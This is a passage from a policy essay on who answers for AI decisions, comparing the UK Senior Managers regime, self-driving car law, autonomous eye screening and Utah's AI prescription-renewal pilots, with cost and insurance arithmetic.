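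Disciplinary boards would need better records than most insurance laws require. Under newer rules for reactors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a plant to keep each operator's examination, answers and grades, and a record of any extra training the operator needed. An insurer could keep the same records for each reviewer, and also record the time spent on each file and the errors missed. A board could then distinguish a careless reviewer from one whose employer allowed only a minute per case.

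Licensing regimes find it harder to ensure that people acquire the underlying professional knowledge. Reactor operators are employed to monitor the plant, so they can learn their job by doing it under supervision. An insurer's doctor needs medical judgement as well as skill in checking AI, and doctors acquire that judgement by treating patients in residency. Accountants acquire theirs by working on real accounts. An examination can show that someone lacks this judgement but cannot supply it. If AI took over the work of residents and junior accountants, a simulator course might not replace the practice they lost.

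The law could reserve some of that work for trainees by requiring them to decide a share of files before seeing the AI's draft. The AI could then check each trainee's decision, and a licensed doctor could settle any disagreement. Patients would benefit from the AI, and trainees would still have to reach their own conclusions. The insurer would lose money, since the trainee's decision would add little to the result.

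The cost might be modest if everyone shared it. The organisation in the earlier staffing example, which spends six minutes reviewing each of ten million decisions, needs 27 new reviewers a year. If each trained for three years at the $175,000 a year that Medicare pays for a resident, the organisation would have 81 trainees at a time and spend about $14.2 million a year on them. That is $1.42 per decision, compared with $15 for six minutes of a reviewer's time. A regulator could charge every insurer this amount for each decision that needs review and give the money to those that train reviewers, so no insurer would gain by leaving the training to its rivals.

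A regulator would also need a way to reduce the requirements if AI systems came to need less oversight. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has begun to do this for reactors designed to stay safe without action by their operators. Its newer rules create a class of "generally licensed reactor operators", whom the plant trains and examines and the Commission does not license individually. *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* sets out how Commission staff should review examinations tailored to the work these operators do. The plants still need qualified people, but the licensing requirements are lighter because the reactors' safety depends less on them.

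## Arrangements that do without a human signing each decision

Even the new reactors will need qualified people. In some other fields, regulators already let a machine's decision take effect before anyone approves it, and sometimes no one ever looks at it. They still want someone to answer for mistakes, so they make a manager or a company responsible for the whole system. If that works, the third step of the accountability argument fails, because an institution can have someone to punish without requiring anyone to sign each decision.

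### A manager who answers for the system

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to penalise senior bankers, who could say they had not known what was going wrong below them. The Senior Managers regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, is meant to remove this excuse. Every senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities and needs a regulator's approval before starting the job.

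If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can fine or ban the manager in charge of that part of the business, but it must prove that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had taken those steps, but dropped the idea before it took effect. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two regulators that run the regime, forbids firms from paying a manager's fine or insuring against it.

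Regulators have already used the regime against a manager after a computer system failed. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, because he had not done enough to make sure the supplier building the system was ready. Abarca was held accountable even though he did not have to approve each transaction that later went wrong, and a manager who buys an AI system from another company could be in much the same position.

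Such cases are rare, so Beccaria's objection to uncertain punishment applies. The regime's best-known penalties went to Jes Staley, a former head of Barclays, for his own behaviour, including trying to identify a whistleblower. In a 2020 evaluation, most firms told regulators that the regime had improved behaviour, but they were judging themselves.

The FCA does not plan special rules for AI and relies on existing ones, including this regime. Whoever runs a bank's technology or manages its risks is normally responsible for its AI systems. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance a manager needs before relying on AI. That is hard to specify when nobody can fully explain how an AI system reaches its answers.

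For a health insurer, a rule like this has one clear advantage over a doctor's signature. In the earlier example, a doctor who reads one file prevents 0.015 errors on average. If the insurer issues 100,000 refusals a year and 2% are wrong, a manager who repairs a fault behind half of the errors prevents 1,000. Even a small chance of a penalty for each error can make that effort worthwhile. Unlike the doctor, the manager can also decide how much time a doctor gets for each file.

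The manager will employ people to test the system and document the results, as evidence of having taken reasonable steps. Some of them will need medical knowledge. But their number depends on how many systems the insurer runs and how often it changes them, and hardly at all on how many refusals it issues.

### A company that answers for the driving

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company answer for how a self-driving car drives. The government must first authorise the car as able to drive, without anyone watching the road, at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. A company, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, then becomes responsible for keeping it that safe. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

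While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat commits no offence if it speeds or runs a red light. They must stay fit to drive and take over if the car signals them to and gives enough warning. If they ignore the signal, they lose this protection.

The Act prevents a company from selling a car as self-driving while relying on the person inside to catch its mistakes. Uber's test car relied on Rafaela Vasquez to watch the road for hours, so it could not have qualified as self-driving, and British law would still have treated her as the driver.

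The company can be fined, ordered to put things right, or stripped of its authorisation, which would stop its cars' self-driving features from being used on the road. Withholding or falsifying safety information is a crime, and prosecutors can also charge the person the company nominated as responsible for that information. The Act therefore keeps some personal liability, but for honesty about the system rather than for each manoeuvre. Independent inspectors can investigate the causes of incidents. Someone injured by the car does not have to wait for these processes to finish, because under a 2018 law the car's insurer pays first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

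The arrangement therefore keeps all three conditions of accountability, and arguably improves explanation, since a car's records are usually more reliable than a driver's memory. It also removes nearly all the drivers. Cars with nobody in charge inside them will need a licensed operator with staff who can respond to problems, but one person can help many cars. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time for around 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

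### A company that answers for a diagnosis

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first AI system allowed to give a diagnostic result without a doctor interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year.

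Its developer, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for wrong results when clinics use the system as directed, and carries malpractice insurance. Michael Abràmoff, the eye specialist who founded the company, argued that a family doctor who cannot read a retinal photograph should not have to answer for the system's reading. Requiring that doctor's signature would have created a moral crumple zone, in which the doctor takes the blame for errors they could not have caught.

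The trial behind the FDA's decision enrolled 900 patients at ten clinics. The system detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and cleared 91% of the others. About 24% of the patients it could assess had more than mild disease. At those rates, it would refer 280 of every 1,000 patients, 209 of them correctly, and miss 31 who should have been referred. If specialists had previously examined all 1,000, they would now examine 72% fewer. Their workload would increase only if they had previously examined fewer than 280.

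Some groups are below that level. In a trial with 164 young people with diabetes, everyone offered the AI test at a clinic visit completed it, while 22% of those told to see an eye specialist did so. But young people have less eye disease than adults, so fewer would need a referral, and many adults already have regular examinations. Specialists would be left to treat disease, which takes more training than ruling it out.

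Digital Diagnostics could accept liability because the task was narrow and the company could measure the error rate against experts' readings of the same eyes. An insurer has no comparable set of correct answers for refusals, and it would have to create one before it or its software supplier could know how much liability it was accepting.

### Utah's waiver for prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether AI can renew prescriptions, a task the law otherwise reserves for licensed professionals. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of AI Policy that can set aside state rules for companies while they test products. The office's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* lists a 12-month limit on the programme, which the state can extend twice.

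The first medical agreement went to Doctronic, a company that offers an AI health assistant and video appointments with doctors. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lets Doctronic's AI authorise prescription renewals directly with a pharmacist. The state's licensing division promises not to treat this as unlicensed practice.

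The division also promises not to discipline a doctor who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. Each renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, but the state has given up the power to take away that doctor's licence just for being named. The promise may not protect a doctor who reviews a case carelessly, since reviewing is more than being named. The promise is hard to reconcile with the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which describes the licensing standards for these doctors as "untouched".

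Patients keep all their legal remedies under the agreement, including the right to sue. Doctronic must either carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or set aside its own money for claims. It had this insurance by the time the pilot started in January 2026.

A patient proves their identity and photographs an old label or pill bottle. The AI checks a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent health changes. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but cannot start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It passes complicated cases to a doctor, and the patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

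The signed agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Published accounts differ on what the figure of 250 refers to. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) follows the agreement and applies it to patients, while JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* applies it to renewals in each class of drug. The state changed the rule after signing the agreement, and a group of medicines now moves to phase two only after 250 prescriptions in that group and the office's approval.

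The change is sensible, because doctors would learn little about blood thinners from 250 renewals of common blood pressure pills. But even if they found no serious error in 250 renewals, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 renewals without a serious error.

### The first five months

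In May 2026 Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9% they wanted more information, which could mean a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of these referrals overcautious.

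Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals and refer the other 280 to a doctor. Doctors would accept about 655 of the renewals and ask for more information on the other 65. They would agree that 193 of the referrals needed a doctor and consider the other 87 unnecessary.

When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case and usually approved the renewal. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The second review could only raise the approval rate from the first doctor's 91%, because it left out the cases the first doctor had approved. Reviewing those as well might have revealed mistakes. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is a better comparison, but two doctors can agree on a wrong decision.

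The results also leave out some of the errors that matter most. The doctors judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had collected, so they could easily miss a problem it hadn't asked about. They also worked for Doctronic and saw the AI's recommendation, which could have encouraged automation bias. The state has since started an independent review.

An earlier update, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident in about three months. Outside testers had found ways to deliberately misuse the system, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have good evidence that the pilot was helping patients.

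The figures allow a rough estimate of the work left for doctors. In phase one, a doctor deals with all 1,000 requests. Phase two changes when the doctor looks at cases but not how many, so it ends per-decision review without saving much labour. In phase three, doctors would handle the 280 referrals and a sample of 36 to 72 renewals, about a third as many cases as in phase one. That would fall to about a quarter if Doctronic also eliminated the overcautious referrals, which its co-founder Adam Oskowitz suggests it could try to do.

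The remaining cases would be harder on average and might take longer. They would suit experienced doctors better than trainees, who would lose the straightforward renewals they could have practised on. Doctors' total work would return to its earlier level only if cheap renewals led to three or four times as many requests. Oskowitz expects systems like this to let doctors manage thousands more patients, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

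### The medical board's objection

Utah's medical licensing board learned about the pilot from the news. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend it. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because a doctor has to check for side effects and drug interactions and decide whether the medicine is still working. Alan Smith, who heads the board but was speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that officials had in effect told members "you don’t have a say in it".

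The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) points out that doctors were still approving every renewal and that the board's role is only advisory. It also objects that board members wrote their letter outside a public meeting. The board could not stop this pilot, but it gained influence over later ones through a working group that the two sides later set up to consider new proposals.

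The state's first point answers only part of the objection, because the board was worried about what would happen once doctors stopped approving every renewal. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gave a fuller answer. It argues that doctors often renew prescriptions from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without asking a doctor. If so, the approval the board wants to keep is often already a formality. The office acknowledges that it has no precise national figures on how carefully doctors review renewals.

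It also concedes to the board that a patient's full medical history matters most in long-term illness, and that the AI may have only a record of which drugs the patient collected. The office considered requiring access to the full record or a free video appointment, but recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to choose one. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, so a strict rule could have excluded many of the people the pilot was meant to help.

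For riskier drugs, the office wanted more human involvement. It proposed that patients on certain blood thinners see a doctor after about 90 days and have a doctor review their treatment twice a year after that. It also recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and the state did so.

Stanford Law School points out another drawback of having AI renew prescriptions. Doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups, and a doctor who sees someone about a blood pressure pill may notice another health problem. Comparing the AI's decisions with a doctor's would not reveal the loss of these check-ups, however often the two agreed.

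The memorandum also found a serious gap in accountability. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient harmed by a bad renewal would have faced these terms even though the agreement preserved the right to sue. The office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the limit on damages for renewals. Utah now forbids companies in the programme from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

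### Where the pilots stand

According to the latest evidence, Doctronic's pilot is still in phase one. Doctors were reviewing every renewal in July 2026, when the Associated Press reported that the company expected to fully automate renewals soon. Fierce Healthcare also reported that the pilot was in phase one seven months after it began. The pilot's first term ended in October 2026, and the state treats any extension as a new decision.

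Meanwhile, Utah has expanded the programme. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) describes three new pilots that could eventually provide treatment without human review. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design exercise plans for women who need pelvic floor therapy. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported in October that neither had started.

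The third company, Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic because its AI can start a treatment. The AI prescribes from a fixed set of creams and gels for adults with mild or moderate acne, based on photographs and answers to questions. A doctor must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, a doctor reviews the prescriptions daily after the AI issues them. After that, a doctor will check a weekly sample. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations.

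Utah's general conditions for pilots like Nolla's require at least 95% agreement before doctors stop approving prescriptions in advance. Doctronic's 91% figure would not meet that standard, but the 97% figure would. Whether an AI system may act alone could therefore depend on how officials count a disagreement between two doctors.

Utah also cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's software might be a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked for FDA permission. A federal decision could restore the requirement for a doctor's approval even if every pilot met the state's targets.

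### Two designs for 2027

State legislatures will soon have to decide whether to make arrangements like Utah's permanent. The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, published a new version of a model bill for them in September 2026. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa, but neither passed. The American Medical Association published a competing framework in October. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a commentary by the physician Azra Bihorac, compares the two.

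Cicero's bill would license companies to diagnose, treat and prescribe through AI with no person supervising each case. A new company would get a provisional licence for two years, then a full one if its AI performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive the provisional licence on its own sworn statement. Other licensing boards could not restrict the use of these services. The regulator would need the approval of two-thirds of a governor-appointed advisory board to materially limit what the services may do.

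Utah's office told the medical board that it had about 40 new proposals to evaluate and asked for help. Under the 90-day rule in Cicero's bill, an office that fell behind would end up licensing companies it had not examined.

Each company would name a doctor as medical director, but the director would have no "per-se professional liability" for what the AI did. That wording could still leave directors liable for their own negligence while protecting them from blame based on their position alone. Britain's Senior Managers regime also doesn't penalise people just for holding a position, but it requires managers to take reasonable steps, and they risk a personal fine if they don't. If medical directors had no such duty, patients would gain little from the appointment beyond knowing who held the post.

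Bihorac mainly objects that a company can be fined or lose its licence, but nobody can ask it to explain a choice as they could a doctor. This is a little too strong, since a court can question a company's staff and read its records. But the staff may still be unable to explain why the AI chose one treatment over another. The bill would also cap some damages for companies in a state's testing programme, which brings back the problem of companies not paying for all the harm they cause.

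The AMA would give permission to a particular function of an AI system, such as renewing certain drugs, rather than to a company as a new kind of medical provider. A footnote describes this permission as "not licensure to practice medicine". It would require evidence at the start and continued good performance afterward. The AMA's later liability brief would divide responsibility according to what each party controls.

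This is still autonomous authorisation, official permission for an AI system to act in a defined role without a human deciding each case. The AMA has therefore accepted in principle that some clinical decisions may not need a doctor's approval. Its framework would protect doctors' work more than Cicero's bill would, because a company would need new evidence for each function. The extra protection would depend on how broadly regulators define a function and who checks the evidence.

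Utah's office has suggested a third possibility, licensing AI systems much as states license doctors, with a "digital residency" that the state would monitor. Experienced doctors would presumably have to supervise the system's early cases, which would leave them less time to teach human residents.

| Arrangement | Who is identifiable | Who has to explain | Who can be penalised | Work left for trained people |
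|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers regime | A named manager | The manager and the firm | Both | Testing and supervising systems |
| Automated Vehicles Act | The authorised company | The company, to regulators and inspectors | The company, and an individual if safety information is false | Engineering, remote help, investigation |
| Autonomous eye screening | The developer | The developer, with trial evidence | The developer | Examining and treating referred patients |
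| Doctronic's pilot in Utah | The company and a named doctor | The company, through logs and monthly reports | The company; the state has waived some discipline of the doctor | Referred cases and samples, after phase two |
| Cicero's model bill | The licensed company and its medical director | The company | The company | No review of each case |
| AMA framework and liability brief | Developer, health system and doctor | Each, for its own part | Each, for what it controls | Functions without authorisation, and checks on the rest |

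### What insurers can and cannot price

Most of these arrangements depend on a company being able to pay for its mistakes, which usually means insurance. An insurer sets a premium by estimating how often claims will occur and how much each will cost. Suppose an AI system renews a million prescriptions a year, one renewal in 100,000 seriously harms a patient, and the average claim is $500,000. The insurer expects ten claims a year, costing $5 million in total, so it must charge $5 per renewal, plus its expenses and profit.

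If the ten errors are independent, the insurer is fairly safe, because it would get more than 20 claims in a year less than once every 500 years. Errors by individual doctors are mostly independent. But every patient of an AI service uses the same software, so one bad update can harm many of them at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an update that harms one patient in 1,000 before anybody notices. That would lead to 1,000 claims costing $500 million in total. On average, this risk adds only another $5 to the cost of a renewal, but the insurer has to be able to pay $500 million in a single year.

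Insurers usually deal with this by limiting what a policy pays. If the limit is $20 million and the loss is $500 million, the company has to find the other $480 million, and a start-up cannot. It is then judgment proof for the worst disaster it could cause, even though it has met a legal requirement to carry insurance. Utah's published conditions require cover for AI errors, but the protection this gives in a disaster depends on the size of the cover.

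Insurers also need to know how often the system goes wrong. Swiss Re, a large reinsurer, could compare Waymo with human drivers because it had claims from 25.3 million driverless miles, and it found 92% fewer injury claims. Doctronic's first five months provide far less information. A company may also replace its AI model before the insurer has learned much about the old one, and patients can take years to discover an injury and sue.

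Some insurers have responded by refusing to cover the risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI, often after testing the system. An insurer that does its own testing needs experts and, unlike the developer, loses money if those experts miss a fault.

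Insurance cannot fully replace personal accountability. An insurer can compensate a patient and pay for a doctor's lawyer, but it cannot serve the doctor's prison sentence or restore a lost licence. Where a regulator bans insurance against fines, as the FCA does, managers also bear the risk of fines themselves. But these penalties deter only people who are still legally exposed to them, and Utah's waiver and Cicero's bill both reduce that exposure.

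An insurer could also require a doctor's approval when the law does not. At $150 an hour, three minutes of a doctor's time costs $7.50 per renewal. In the example, the expected losses are $10 per renewal, so a doctor would have to prevent three-quarters of them to be worth paying for, and experiments on human review suggest that few would. If a drug were ten times as dangerous, the expected losses would be $100 and the doctor would need to prevent only 7.5% of them. Insurers would then have a financial reason to require a doctor's approval for drugs such as blood thinners and let the software renew the rest alone.
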